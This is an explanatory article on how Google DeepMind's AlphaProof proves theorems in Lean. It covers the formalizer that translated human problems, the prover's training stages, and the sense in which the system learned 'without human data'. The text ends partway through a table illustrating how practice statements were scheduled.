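# Human problems, Lean and Mathlib in AlphaProof: which parts learned without human data

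## Lean, AlphaProof and three meanings of "without human data"

AlphaProof is Google DeepMind's system for proving mathematical statements. It writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that expresses claims and proofs as code and checks each proof automatically. AlphaProof became widely known in July 2024, when it and a companion geometry program together reached silver-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for pre-university students.

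Google DeepMind's announcement, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), presented AlphaProof as a system that "trains itself". It also linked AlphaProof to AlphaZero, the company's earlier program, which learned chess, shogi and Go without seeing a human play them. The comparison is only partly apt, because AlphaProof practiced on problems written by people, in a language designed by people, with a library of mathematics built by volunteers. Whether it learned "without human data" depends on what counts as data and which part of the system is meant.

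### How a proof becomes code

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose and symbols, and other mathematicians check them. This works well most of the time, but errors can go unnoticed for years. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues) cites an erroneous proof of the four color conjecture as an example. Language models make the problem worse because they produce fluent arguments with wrong steps. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release from the journal Nature, gives the difficulty of verifying such reasoning as the reason for moving to a formal system. Writing formal proofs can be laborious, however. *HyperTree Proof Search* reports that formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took more than 20 person-years.

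A small example shows what such code looks like. Take three natural numbers n, m and k, and suppose that n ≤ m. Then n + k ≤ m + k. Lample and colleagues use this fact to introduce Lean, and *Lean-STaR* (2024), a paper on training models to write out their reasoning between proof steps, has a version for the current Lean 4. A slightly shorter one runs:

```lean
theorem add_same (n m k : Nat) (h : n ≤ m) : n + k ≤ m + k := by
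  induction k with
  | zero => exact h
  | succ k ih => exact Nat.succ_le_succ ih
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement, which is the mathematical claim written in Lean's language. It introduces the three numbers, assumes n ≤ m under the label `h`, and states the conclusion. A formal statement doesn't need a proof. An author can write `sorry` in place of one, and Lean records that the proof is missing. This matters for AlphaProof because its training required very many statements but no accompanying proofs.

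The word `by` opens the proof proper, which consists of tactics. A tactic is a command that carries out one step. It acts on the proof state, which lists the goals still open and the facts available for each. At the start of the example there is one goal:

```
h : n ≤ m
⊢ n + k ≤ m + k
```

The sign `⊢` marks the goal. As the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs* chapter defines it, a tactic either fails or succeeds, and success leaves a list of new goals, called subgoals, which may be empty. Someone who tried `exact h` straight away, meaning "the fact `h` is exactly what we want", would get an error, because `h` concerns n and m without the added k. The tactic `induction k` does succeed. Induction proves a claim for every natural number by proving it for zero and then showing that, if it holds for some k, it holds for k + 1. So the one goal becomes two:

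```
case zero
h : n ≤ m
⊢ n + 0 ≤ m + 0

case succ
h : n ≤ m
ih : n + k ≤ m + k
⊢ n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1)
```

In the first case `exact h` now works. Lean's definition of addition makes n + 0 the same as n, so the goal is n ≤ m, which is the assumption `h`. The second case also provides the induction hypothesis, `ih`, that the claim holds for k. The library theorem `Nat.succ_le_succ` adds 1 to both sides of an inequality. Applying it to `ih` gives (n + k) + 1 ≤ (m + k) + 1, which is the goal by the definition of addition. No goals remain, so the proof is complete.

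Tactics assemble a proof term, a complete and explicit record of the argument, which Lean then checks. Lean treats a proposition as a type (a kind of data, such as "natural number") and a proof as an item of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the item has the right type. A small component called the kernel does this and, according to the official Lean manual, nothing else. A faulty tactic may therefore produce a confusing error message, but it cannot get a false theorem past the kernel. The kernel is also software, however, and can have bugs. Carneiro (2026), in *Lean4Lean*, reports one that threatened the soundness of the system, found through a project to verify the checker itself and since fixed.

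The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* chapter distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem states. If someone had typed the conclusion above as n ≤ m + k, which is also true and easier to prove, Lean would have accepted a proof of it. When a formal statement comes from a problem in ordinary language, only comparing it with the original can settle whether the translation is faithful, meaning that the two mean the same thing.

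This arrangement is attractive for machine learning because Lean accepts any valid proof, without needing a reference solution to compare it with. *Lean-STaR* tested its model on 244 competition problems in Lean from a benchmark called miniF2F. The benchmark includes no proof for 162 of them, and the model proved 48 of those.

### AlphaZero, and why theorems are a different game

DeepMind's original Go program, AlphaGo, first learned from databases of games, which later versions replaced with self-play (*Learning to Play*, 2026). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended self-play to three games with a program called AlphaZero. AlphaZero started with the rules and a neural network with random settings. For any position, the network gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final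 result. A search through 800 simulated lines of play then produces better move probabilities, π, which the program uses to play both sides. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win). Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a penalty on large weights, which pulls the estimate toward the real outcome and the move probabilities toward those of the search. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens what succeeds. After four hours of training, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, then the world-champion chess program, and the finished version lost none of the games in a 100-game match. It saw no human games, but during training it discovered all twelve of the most popular human openings.

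Proving theorems in Lean looks like a similar game. A slide on the Lean website (2026) is headed "Tactics are like game moves". By extension, the proof state is like the board, and an empty list of goals is like checkmate. Lample and colleagues, who built a prover partly on AlphaZero's model, found two important differences. AlphaZero chose among 4,672 encoded chess moves, with the illegal ones masked out, whereas tactics are written as text and their number is unlimited. Their prover also had to close every subgoal that a tactic opened, while a chess program can concentrate on the replies its opponent is most likely to make.

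AlphaZero could start from random play because a chess program that moves at random still finishes its games and wins some of them, which gives it something to learn from. A prover that writes its tactics as text has an unlimited choice of moves, and Lample and colleagues judged that one with random settings would never produce a valid tactic. They therefore began by training theirs on proofs of about 24,000 theorems from Mathlib, the community-written library for Lean.

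A prover also needs suitable problems to practice on. AlphaZero never ran short of suitable games, because every game of chess starts from the same position and in self-play the opponent improves at the same rate as the player. Theorem proving has no opponent, and each theorem is a new starting position, so somebody has to keep supplying theorems. Lample and colleagues' prover practiced on Mathlib theorems and on 327 other statements that came without proofs. By the end of the first day, it had attempted each of the 327 about 250 times on average and proved 110. After a week, it had proved 139. Most of the extra practice had gone into problems that were either already solved or still too hard.

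The same researchers also tried having a program make up the theorems, in a much simpler setting where the only moves were basic rules for rearranging equations and inequalities. A random generator produced an unlimited supply of statements with their proofs. The model soon reached perfect accuracy on them, and the team used a separate set of identities for the reinforcement stage. The experiment shows that an endless supply of problems is not enough if they don't get harder, as they do automatically in self-play. The setting was narrow, though, and the result does not show that invented problems must always be too easy.

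### AlphaProof in outline

DeepMind began work on AlphaProof in 2022, announced it on July 25, 2024, and published the method in Nature on November 12, 2025. The system has two main learned parts, a formalizer and a prover. The formalizer is a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, further trained to translate ordinary mathematical writing into Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it translated the statements of roughly a million human problems for AlphaProof. The prover is a separate network that started as a pre-trained language model, and it searches for tactics that prove or disprove a statement. Lean checks each proof. When one passes, training reinforces the choices that led to it, using AlphaZero's algorithm, and the prover goes on to harder statements. For a very difficult problem, this training can also run on variants of the problem during the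 attempt. DeepMind used this method, called test-time reinforcement learning, during the 2024 contest.

Lean plays roughly the role in AlphaProof that the rules of the game play in AlphaZero, and the formalizer provides the starting positions, since there is no self-play to generate them. Google DeepMind said that the very small amount of human-written formal mathematics had held back earlier work. Problems in ordinary language are plentiful, and the formalizer has to translate only the question because Lean can check any proof. AlphaProof got around the shortage of formal mathematics by drawing heavily on these human-written problems, so a plain yes or no to "did it learn without human data?" would mislead.

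### Three senses of the phrase

People who describe a system as free of human data may be making any of three claims:

1. There were no human solutions to imitate. The system did not learn its moves or proofs from examples by people. For a prover this rules out human proofs in Lean, and also worked solutions in ordinary prose, if a network read them in earlier training.
2. There were no human-chosen problems. The system, or some automatic process, came up with its own practice material, and nobody selected or wrote the questions.
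3. There were no human-made concepts and tools. The system worked out for itself the definitions, intermediate results and methods that it reasons with.

A system can satisfy one of these senses without satisfying the others. A prover that finds its own proofs for all of a textbook's exercises satisfies the first sense but not the second. In the random-generator experiment, no person wrote the practice statements or the proofs, but people wrote the rules for rearranging them, so it satisfies the first two senses but not the third. The answer may also differ between parts of one system, or between stages of the same network's training. General text and code, which make up most of what a language model reads, fall partly under the first sense, to the extent that they contain solutions, and partly under the third, because they also contain notation and ideas.

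AlphaZero met the first two. Its network started from random settings and copied nobody, and every position it trained on came from its own games. Silver and colleagues list the help it had on the third: perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to work out the position after each move, tell when a game was over and score it; a network shaped to fit the grid of the board; the typical number of legal moves, which set how much randomness to add to the search; and a limit on the length of games.

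The rules gave AlphaZero little help, because the rules of chess contain hardly any advice on how to play well. Stockfish relied on features that people had devised, such as pawn structure and king safety, along with an opening book and tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero had none of these, and it learned whatever it knew about king safety from wins and losses.

The same line is harder to draw in mathematics. The logic that Lean's kernel enforces is a fair counterpart to the rules of chess, but most problems can't be stated in it until somebody defines terms such as "prime number" or "polynomial". These definitions are part of the rules, in that they fix what the question is. A stock of proved theorems is more like an opening book, since it spares the prover work that others have already done. Tactics fit the comparison less well, because Lean users can write new ones and so add stronger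 moves to the game, which nobody can do in chess. Even the four lines of code above need definitions of addition and of ≤, a ready-made tactic for induction, and the theorem `Nat.succ_le_succ`. Mathlib supplies such things on a far larger scale, and already had 73 contributors when *The Lean Mathematical Library* (The mathlib Community, 2020) described it. DeepMind's announcement ends by thanking the people behind Lean and Mathlib, and says that AlphaProof would not have been possible without them.

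## Translating a million human problems into Lean

Mathlib gave AlphaProof a vocabulary, but far too few problems to practice on. Other proof assistants were also short of formal material. The Archive of Formal Proofs, for the proof assistant Isabelle, is one of the largest collections of machine-checked mathematics. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) put its size at 180 megabytes, less than 0.18% of the training data for Codex, OpenAI's programming model at the time.

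DeepMind got around this by having a model translate ordinary mathematics into formal code. The idea, called autoformalization, was several years old when DeepMind used it for AlphaProof.

### Earlier attempts at automatic translation

The first translators followed handwritten rules. According to the survey *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), many of them accepted only a restricted form of English with a fixed grammar, so mathematicians had to learn to write in it. Systems that learned from examples were more flexible, but most of the early ones needed many sentences paired with their formal versions, and hardly any such pairs existed.

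Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, argued for solving this problem first. *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2019), a draft of a paper published the following year, gives three reasons against building a system that reasons only formally, though such a system would be simpler because it could do without natural language. It would still need a wide range of formal statements to train on. If left to build up its own definitions, it would produce mathematics so alien that people could hardly decipher it. And someone would have to formalize each new field by hand.

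Szegedy considered letting the system find its own problems. It would need some measure of which statements are interesting, and nobody knew how to define one. A theorem that looks pointless today may matter in another field decades later. Szegedy concluded that the safest option was to use the whole of human mathematics. People had formalized only a tiny part of it, so the system would have to read the rest in natural language. This is an argument against doing without human-chosen problems, the second of the three senses of "without human data".

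In the simplest design in Szegedy's draft, a translator writes several formal candidates for each statement, and a prover tries to prove or refute them until it finds one that is true but not trivially true. Successful translations then become training examples for the translator. Szegedy expected problems with this design. The first translator might be too weak to get the loop started. If the filter let mistranslations through, the translator would train on its own mistakes and get steadily worse. It might also produce many incorrect statements that nobody could verify, or work in one branch of mathematics without spreading to others. Szegedy preferred a less direct scheme, in which the translator only estimates where the formal statement lies in a numerical map of meanings, and a second program explores true theorems until it reaches one nearby.

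AlphaProof looks more like the design that Szegedy distrusted. Its formalizer writes candidate statements directly, and its prover attempts to prove or disprove them. This could work anyway because DeepMind needed the translations as exercises for the prover, whereas Szegedy wanted a correct formal version of the mathematical literature.

### What Wu and colleagues found in 2022

Szegedy also worked with Wu and Jiang to try the simple approach on contest problems. They used a general language model with no special training. Their prompt gave it a few problems with their Isabelle versions, followed by a new problem, and the model continued the pattern by translating the new problem into Isabelle. For the main tests, the prompt had ten examples from the same subject as the new problem.

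One of their test cases, from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to prove that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. Codex wrote a statement in which f is a function on the natural numbers, the equation is assumed for all n, and the conclusion to be proved is `False`. This translation is exactly right, and it required the model to restate "there is no function" as a contradiction. Codex did worse on a school problem about a linear function, where it wrote `linear f` as though Isabelle already had that notion in the form it needed. After the researchers added a related problem about a line to the prompt, Codex translated the school problem perfectly.

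Wu and colleagues then checked 150 of Codex's translations by hand. They drew the problems at random from three subjects in MATH, a dataset of 12,500 school contest problems. Codex had translated 38 of them (25.3%) perfectly. The most common fault, found in 46 translations, was failing to match an everyday notion such as "the greatest possible value" to the right formal definition. In 26 translations, an assumption was missing or inconsistent. One translation can have several faults, so these counts overlap.

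The next experiment used translations to train a prover, Thor, which had already learned from human proofs in Isabelle. Codex translated 3,908 problems from the same three subjects, and 3,363 of the results (86%) were syntactically correct. Only about 25% of the translations in the hand-checked sample were perfect, so most of the statements used in training were probably wrong in some way. Thor proved 782 of the new statements, trained on those proofs together with its original material, and proved 1,011 in a second round. Its score on the test half of miniF2F, the benchmark of competition problems, rose from 29.9% to 34.0% after the first round and 35.2% after the second.

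The researchers didn't compare a prover trained on good translations with one trained on bad ones, so the gain may have come mostly from the minority that were faithful. Still, training on the whole collection improved the prover, even though most of the translations were wrong. AlphaProof's training also relied on imperfect translations being useful, with more than 20,000 times as many statements.

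### The formalizer and its problems

Google DeepMind both prompted Gemini and fine-tuned it (trained it further) to translate problems for AlphaProof. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025), a later paper on another translation model, suggests why this combination makes sense. The paper separates two abilities that translation requires: knowing how to express each concept in the formal language, and understanding the problem well enough to make the two versions match. In its case study, a strong general model lacked the formal knowledge and made mistakes in the code, while a specialized translator wrote proper Lean but misread the problem. Gemini already had a broad grasp of ordinary language, and fine-tuning could improve its Lean.

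DeepMind's announcement doesn't describe the examples used for fine-tuning. A commentator's blog post, *alphaproof and the imo*, refers to them only as Lean data. One fairly easy way to make matched pairs is to have a model translate existing formal statements into English. Wu and colleagues found this direction much easier than the reverse. Codex translated 29 of 38 Isabelle statements more or less correctly, though they marked these more leniently because they assumed a human reader would correct obvious slips. Whether or not DeepMind did the same, the formalizer depended on plenty of human data, because Gemini learned language from human text and people also created the notation it was learning to write.

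The announcement says training covered a wide range of difficulties and topics, but it doesn't name the books, websites or datasets that the million problems came from, or say what share came from contests. A million problems is eighty times as many as MATH contains, so the team must have gathered them much more widely than Wu and colleagues did.

Some Lean users at first doubted that the problems came from humans. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard guessed that they must be synthetic, because he wasn't convinced that automatic translation was good enough yet. Eric Wieser, a member of the AlphaProof team, confirmed in the same discussion that the system trained on formal statements translated from informal ones.

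In July 2024, forum users talked of one million problems becoming 100 million formal statements. The 2025 figure, in Nature Asia's press release and an Ars Technica article, *DeepMind's latest* (2025), is 80 million, or about 80 for each problem. The abstract of the research paper, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), gives only "millions". The 80 million figure is the better one to use because it accompanied the publication of the method. The earlier number may just have been a rounder estimate.

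The growth from one million problems to a hundred million formal statements puzzled people. Stanislas Polu, a researcher who had worked on similar provers, suggested that most of the extra statements were intermediate goals taken from formalized solutions. In that case, AlphaProof would have received much of the human argument by practicing on its steps. But the announcement describes the translation of problem statements, and DeepMind's accounts give no sign that the formalizer translated solutions. David Silver, who advised the project, gave a simpler explanation in a talk. According to Jason Rute's October 2024 summary on the forum, the team formalized each problem in many different ways.

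Many contest problems ask for a number or a set instead of a proof. A formal statement has to make a claim, so "find the smallest value of c" needs an answer before Lean can check a proof of it. Wu and colleagues added the known answer to the end of each problem. That answer is part of a human solution, although usually a small part compared with the proof. The announcement doesn't explain how the formalizer handled such questions in training. It could have copied answers from the source or guessed them, and a wrong guess would merely have produced a false statement.

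### One problem in three versions

Suppose the formalizer receives the exercise "Show that a/b + b/a ≥ 2 for positive a and b." It might write any of these three statements.

```lean
theorem faithful (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) :
    a / b + b / a ≥ 2 := by sorry

theorem positivity_omitted (a b : ℝ) :
    a / b + b / a ≥ 2 := by sorry

theorem contradictory (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
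    (hab : a + b < 0) : a / b + b / a ≥ 2 := by sorry
```

Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. It checks that the brackets match, that every name is defined, and that the types fit together. The types fit here because `ℝ` stands for the real numbers, on which division and ≥ are defined. Lean doesn't check whether a version is faithful to the original problem.

The faithful version requires a real proof. The prover has to find the square (a − b)², which can't be negative, so a² + b² ≥ 2ab. Because a and b are positive, it can then divide both sides by ab to get a/b + b/a ≥ 2.

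Without the two positivity assumptions the claim is false. At a = 1 and b = −1, the left side is −1 + (−1) = −2. A prover can't prove this version, but it can prove the negation, that the inequality does not hold for all real a and b:

```lean
theorem disproof : ¬ ∀ a b : ℝ, a / b + b / a ≥ 2 := by
  intro h
  have h1 := h 1 (-1)
  norm_num at h1
```

The first tactic introduces the assumption that the inequality always holds. The next applies it to 1 and −1, and `norm_num` does the arithmetic and finds the contradiction. Lean checks this proof as strictly as any other. The prover had to find the pair (1, −1), and looking for a counterexample is a useful skill in mathematics.

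The contradictory version assumes that a and b are positive and that their sum is negative, which is impossible. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem is true, and one tactic, `linarith`, proves it by adding the first two assumptions and comparing the result with the third. The proof doesn't use the fractions, and the same method would prove 1 = 2.

The translation may also get the types wrong. *StepFun-Formalizer* points out that problems in English often leave out whether a letter stands for a whole number or a real one. Lean requires this information. If the translator declared a and b to be natural numbers, Lean's division would round down. Then 2/3 + 3/2 would come to 0 + 1, and the inequality would fail for a reason unrelated to the original problem.

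### Why wrong translations can still be useful

The prover learns from Lean's verdict on the formal statement it is given, and that verdict is correct even if the statement mistranslates the original problem. The prover can therefore still learn from a mistranslated problem if it finds an answer. According to Rute's summary of Silver's talk, the team was happy with a translation whether the resulting statement was true or false, since either was valid practice. Thomas Hubert, one of the project's three leaders, said in *DeepMind’s latest* that "there are many ways you can capitalize on approximate translations".

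Translations made for other purposes need to be more accurate. *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes turning a written description of what a program should do into formal conditions that a computer can check. If the translation omits a condition, a program that doesn't do its job may still pass the check. AlphaProof's contest problems were a similar case, and people translated them by hand.

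Wrong translations waste training effort. A prover can spend a long time on a statement that is false in some obscure way or too hard to prove. Contradictory statements are quick to settle, but they teach the prover little beyond checking the assumptions first. According to *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), some developers of training data for provers filter translated statements with quality scores from a model, checks for contradictory assumptions, and judgments of whether the whole statement is faithful. AlphaProof could also limit the damage later, because its training schedule almost stopped returning to statements the prover had reliably proved and dropped those it had disproved.

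Making many versions of each problem raises the odds that at least one is faithful. Suppose each attempt has a 25% chance, the rate Wu and colleagues found for Codex, and attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts is faithful is then 1 − 0.75ⁿ, or about 94% for ten attempts and almost 100% for eighty. In practice attempts aren't independent. A model that can't express "linear function" in Lean is likely to get it wrong each time, so the real odds would be lower for some kinds of problem. The prover also works without identifying the faithful version. For people who need a single correct statement, *Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024) proposes a method for choosing among several translations.

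Faithful Lean versions of the same problem can also differ. For example, Lean has more than one way to count the members of a set. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 Olympiad problems, wrote his own Lean statements for them and discussed the choices on the forum. He liked to break up a long problem with separate definitions, whereas DeepMind's style is to put everything into the assumptions of a single theorem. Different library theorems apply to each form, so a prover that has practiced on only one form may get stuck on another.

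The versions also vary in difficulty. An extra assumption usually makes a problem easier, and a missing one may make it harder or false. Lample and colleagues found that most of their prover's extra practice went into problems that were already solved or still too hard. Slightly easier versions of the hard problems might help with this by giving the prover an intermediate step. Neither DeepMind's announcement nor the supplementary file reports an experiment comparing eighty versions with one, so how much each effect contributed is a matter of judgment.

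The formalizer produced some of the 80 million statements by mistake, so nobody had set those problems, but they can hardly be called free of human data. An inequality about a/b and b/a keeps the same subject when an assumption is missing, and eighty versions of it don't add a new branch of mathematics. The people who wrote the original million problems supplied the subjects and most of what makes the questions interesting. AlphaProof's main training therefore wasn't free of human data in the second sense.

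### How good are the translations?

DeepMind tested its formalizer on an internal benchmark of 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and 50 from the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. The Olympiad problems date from 2000 to 2022 and the Putnam problems from 1962 to 2022, all from even-numbered years. The supplementary file to the paper by Hubert and colleagues lists the problems by name but gives no success rates. Even a high score would need to be interpreted with care, because contest problems are a fairly easy test of translation. Wu and colleagues chose them partly because existing libraries already contained most of the definitions the problems needed. When they tried Codex on a theorem about products of compact spaces, from university topology, it confused different kinds of product.

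A success rate also depends heavily on what counts as success. The easiest measure to compute is the compile rate, the share of translations that Lean accepts as well formed. All three versions of the a/b exercise compile, so a model that wrote them would have a compile rate of 100%, though only one is faithful. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* reports that audits of existing benchmarks have also found missing and added assumptions that compilation doesn't reveal.

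Another approach is to compare each translation with a reference written by a person. The simplest score for this, BLEU, measures overlap in wording. Wu and colleagues used it to compare models, and larger versions of Google's PaLM model scored higher than smaller ones. But the version without positivity would also score well, because it is the faithful one with two short assumptions removed and so shares nearly all its wording with a correct reference.

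A stricter comparison requires a Lean proof that the translation and the reference are equivalent. The best-known test of this kind is BEq. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for evaluating such measures, finds that BEq and a later variant reject some correct translations because their form differs too much from the reference. A more powerful prover might accept more of these, but it could also accept wrong translations, because any two provable theorems are logically equivalent. It could prove the contradictory version of the exercise and the faithful one separately, which is enough to establish that they are equivalent. The test therefore has to allow only fairly direct proofs, and so it misses some correct translations.

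Expert readers avoid most of these traps, and *SHADOWBENCH* treats their judgment as reliable, but they can't check many statements. At one minute per statement, one person working day and night would need about 150 years to check 80 million.

Researchers have increasingly used language models as judges instead. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra are each given the original problem and the Lean statement and told to look for missing or added assumptions and for changes to numbers, types and definitions. They may also answer that they are uncertain, for example if a diagram is missing. These instructions cover both faults in the a/b example. The standard varies between studies. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tells its judge not to be picky, and counts a translation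 as faithful only if it compiles and scores at least 9 out of 10. A percentage obtained this way isn't directly comparable with the 25.3% that Wu and colleagues got by reading 150 translations themselves and accepting only perfect ones.

The judges need checking too. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) compares its model judge with blinded human reviewers on both the translations the judge accepted and those it rejected. This matters because a judge that approves nearly everything would agree with the reviewers on most good translations but be useless as a filter. The paper uses Lean to settle whether a statement compiles and, in some cases, whether two accepted translations are equivalent.

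Writing a proof is another good way to find mistakes in a statement. When Myers posted his Lean version of Problem 5 from the 2024 Olympiad on the forum, he warned that formal statements without solutions have "a significant chance of containing mistakes" that writing a proof would have revealed. Some weeks later he finished a full formal solution, and the statement turned out to be correct. A prover can provide some of the same evidence automatically. If it disproves a statement whose original is a known theorem, the translation must be wrong, and if it proves a hard Olympiad problem in one line, somebody should check whether the assumptions contradict each other.

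## How the prover was trained, and on whose text and proofs

The formalizer gave AlphaProof plenty of statements, but the prover had to be able to write Lean before it could practice on them. It went through two stages of training on human material before it tried a single translated problem, and some of that material stayed in use afterward. AlphaZero had learned its games without this preparation. *Alphaproof*, notes on a lecture in an online Berkeley course, calls that approach the "Zero" philosophy, in which an agent learns to master an environment from a blank slate.

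The supplement to the paper by Hubert and colleagues gives the size of each stage. In the table below, a token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. A training step is one adjustment of the network, usually after it processes a batch of 4,096 examples.

| Stage | Training material | Who produced it | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 300 billion tokens of mathematics and code | Mostly people | 3 million |
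| Fine-tuning | 300,000 single proof steps from Mathlib | Mathlib's contributors | 500 |
| Main reinforcement learning | 90% steps from new proofs, 10% Mathlib steps | The prover; Mathlib's contributors | 1 million |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | 75% steps from new proofs, 25% earlier examples | The prover; for the earlier examples, both | 2.5 million |

### The network and its pre-training

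The prover has 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small for a language model. An 18-layer encoder converts the proof state into numerical form, and a 24-layer decoder uses this to write a tactic one token at a time. The network also estimates how promising the state is. These outputs correspond to AlphaZero's move probabilities and its estimate of the game's result, except that the moves are text.

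Google DeepMind's announcement said only that AlphaProof used a pre-trained language model. Julian Schrittwieser, a co-author of the Nature paper, gave more detail in a blog post. According to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on that post from November 2025, the team pre-trained the network only on mathematics and code, not on large-scale web text. To get as much as possible out of this smaller collection, the team trained the network both to predict the next token of a text and to fill in blanked-out passages, a task called span reconstruction.

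The network trained on the same material many times. Each example could contain up to 1,024 tokens for the encoder and 256 for the decoder. If most examples were close to those limits, 3 million steps of 4,096 examples each would total almost 16 trillion tokens, or about 50 passes through the collection.

People wrote most of this text. That much mathematics almost certainly includes many worked solutions in ordinary prose, and the code may well have included Lean files. So the prover had human solutions to learn from before its reinforcement learning began. Pre-training could have taught it mainly notation and programming conventions, or it could also have taught it strategies, such as looking for a square when proving an inequality. DeepMind's figures don't separate these effects.

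### 300,000 steps from Mathlib

The next stage trained the prover on state-tactic pairs from human proofs in Lean. Each pair consists of a proof state and the tactic a person used there. For example, the short proof that n + k ≤ m + k yields three pairs. The first pairs the state whose goal is `n + k ≤ m + k` with the tactic `induction k`. The other two pair each resulting case with the `exact` command that closes it.

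The pairs gave the network the same kind of input it would later get during a search, together with an example of a good response. The prover would have learned this less directly from Mathlib's files, because they contain the tactics but usually not the proof states between them, which Lean works out when it runs the proof.

The stage was very short, with only 500 steps of 4,096 examples each. That comes to about 2 million examples, so the network went through each pair about seven times. The decoder's limit in this stage was 64 tokens, so all 300,000 human tactics together contain at most 19 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the pre-training collection.

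*AlphaProof Paper* gives a different number, 200,000 proofs. The figure of 300,000 pairs is better because it comes from the supplementary file. Each pair is a single proof step, so the number of complete proofs may be much smaller. The network can still learn a whole proof one step at a time if the dataset includes every step.

Lample and colleagues judged that a prover with random settings would never produce a valid tactic. After pre-training, AlphaProof's network was far from random, and it might have written some valid Lean without training on Mathlib. *alphaproof and the imo* suggests that this training gave the prover "a general feel for Lean", including its common moves. The training would also have passed on the habits of Mathlib's contributors, such as which tactic to try first on an inequality.

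### One round of practice

The main reinforcement learning ran over the weeks before the 2024 Olympiad. Each round had four stages:

1. A scheduling program called the matchmaker chose a formal statement, set a limit on the search, and decided whether the prover should prove the statement or disprove it. The chance of each was 50%.
2. The prover searched for a sequence of tactics that would leave no open goals.
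3. Lean checked the result.
4. If the proof was valid, its state-tactic pairs could become training examples, and the network learned to make those tactics more likely in those states.

Disproving a statement means proving its negation, so it needs no separate method. After disproving the a/b exercise without its positivity assumptions, for instance, the network may be more likely to try numbers of opposite sign when another inequality lacks them.

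A statement cannot have both a proof and a disproof unless Lean's logic is inconsistent, so about half the attempts on an unsettled statement are bound to fail. These attempts take a lot of computation, but the formalizer made enough mistakes to justify them. Hubert and colleagues found that it correctly translated about 60% of a set of representative Olympiad problems on its first try. A prover that never looked for disproofs would have spent much of its time on false statements it could not settle.

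### How the search works

A search consists of many simulations, each of which follows one path through the tree of possible proofs. At a new proof state, the network proposes six tactics. Lean runs them, rejects any that fail, and returns the new states. Six is a tiny fraction of the possible tactics, so the search uses progressive sampling (the supplementary file's term), which normally means requesting more tactics at states the search keeps returning to.

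The network seems to influence the search mainly through the tactics it proposes. AlphaZero also used its network's probabilities to decide which moves to examine most. AlphaProof does something similar, but with a "prior temperature" of 200. If this works in the usual way, the program raises each probability to the power 1/200 before comparing tactics. A tactic with 100 times the probability of another would then have an advantage of only about 2%. Estimates of how promising the new states are, and the results of further search, would soon outweigh that advantage.

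If Mathlib's contributors hardly ever used some tactic in a certain kind of state, the network would at first rarely generate it there, and the search can't try a tactic that the network never generates. But the network samples tactics at random according to its probabilities, so it occasionally generates unusual ones. When one of them leads to a valid proof, training makes it more likely, whether or not a person would have thought of it. Over a million training steps, this could make the prover's proofs very different from the human examples it learned from.

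When a tactic such as induction leaves several subgoals, the search has to prove all of them. *AlphaProof Paper* describes a special node in the search tree that handles this case by passing back the value of the hardest subgoal. If one subgoal looks as if it needs two more steps and the other fifteen, the search rates the split by the fifteen-step subgoal, because proving the easy one is no use if the hard one turns out to be impossible.

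DeepMind's AlphaProof paper reports that training rewarded the prover for each statement it proved or disproved and penalized it for each step it took. The penalty favors short proofs, but nothing in the reward favors proofs that people can follow. The penalty also makes the prover's value estimates more informative, since a state close to a proof gets a higher value than one many steps away.

When a search succeeds, the learner adjusts the network to reduce roughly

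−log p(tactic | state) + 0.001 × (error in the estimated value).

The first part gets smaller as the network gives a higher probability to the tactic that worked. It has the same form as the fine-tuning task, in which the network also learned to predict a tactic from a state. A person chose the tactic in a Mathlib pair, while the prover's own search found it in a pair from reinforcement learning. The two kinds of example are otherwise interchangeable, so they were easy to mix.

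### Choosing what to practice on

AlphaProof had no opponent to keep the difficulty about right, so the matchmaker had to do this job with a fixed stock of statements. It sorted them into four groups and gave each a weight:

- 1.0 for "interesting" statements, probably new ones and those that the prover had solved only some of the time
- 0.1 for undecided statements, which had resisted both proof and disproof
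- 0.001 for fully proved statements
- 0 for disproved statements

If the weights apply to individual statements, the matchmaker chose an interesting one 10 times as often as an undecided one and 1,000 times as often as one that was fully proved. The effect on the whole schedule also depends on the size of each group. Here is an invented stock of 1,000 statements:

| Group | Statements | Total weight | Share of attempts |
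|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 100 | 100 | 76.6% |
| Undecided | 300 | 30 | 23.0% |
| Fully proved | 500 | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| Disproved | 100 | 0 | 0% |

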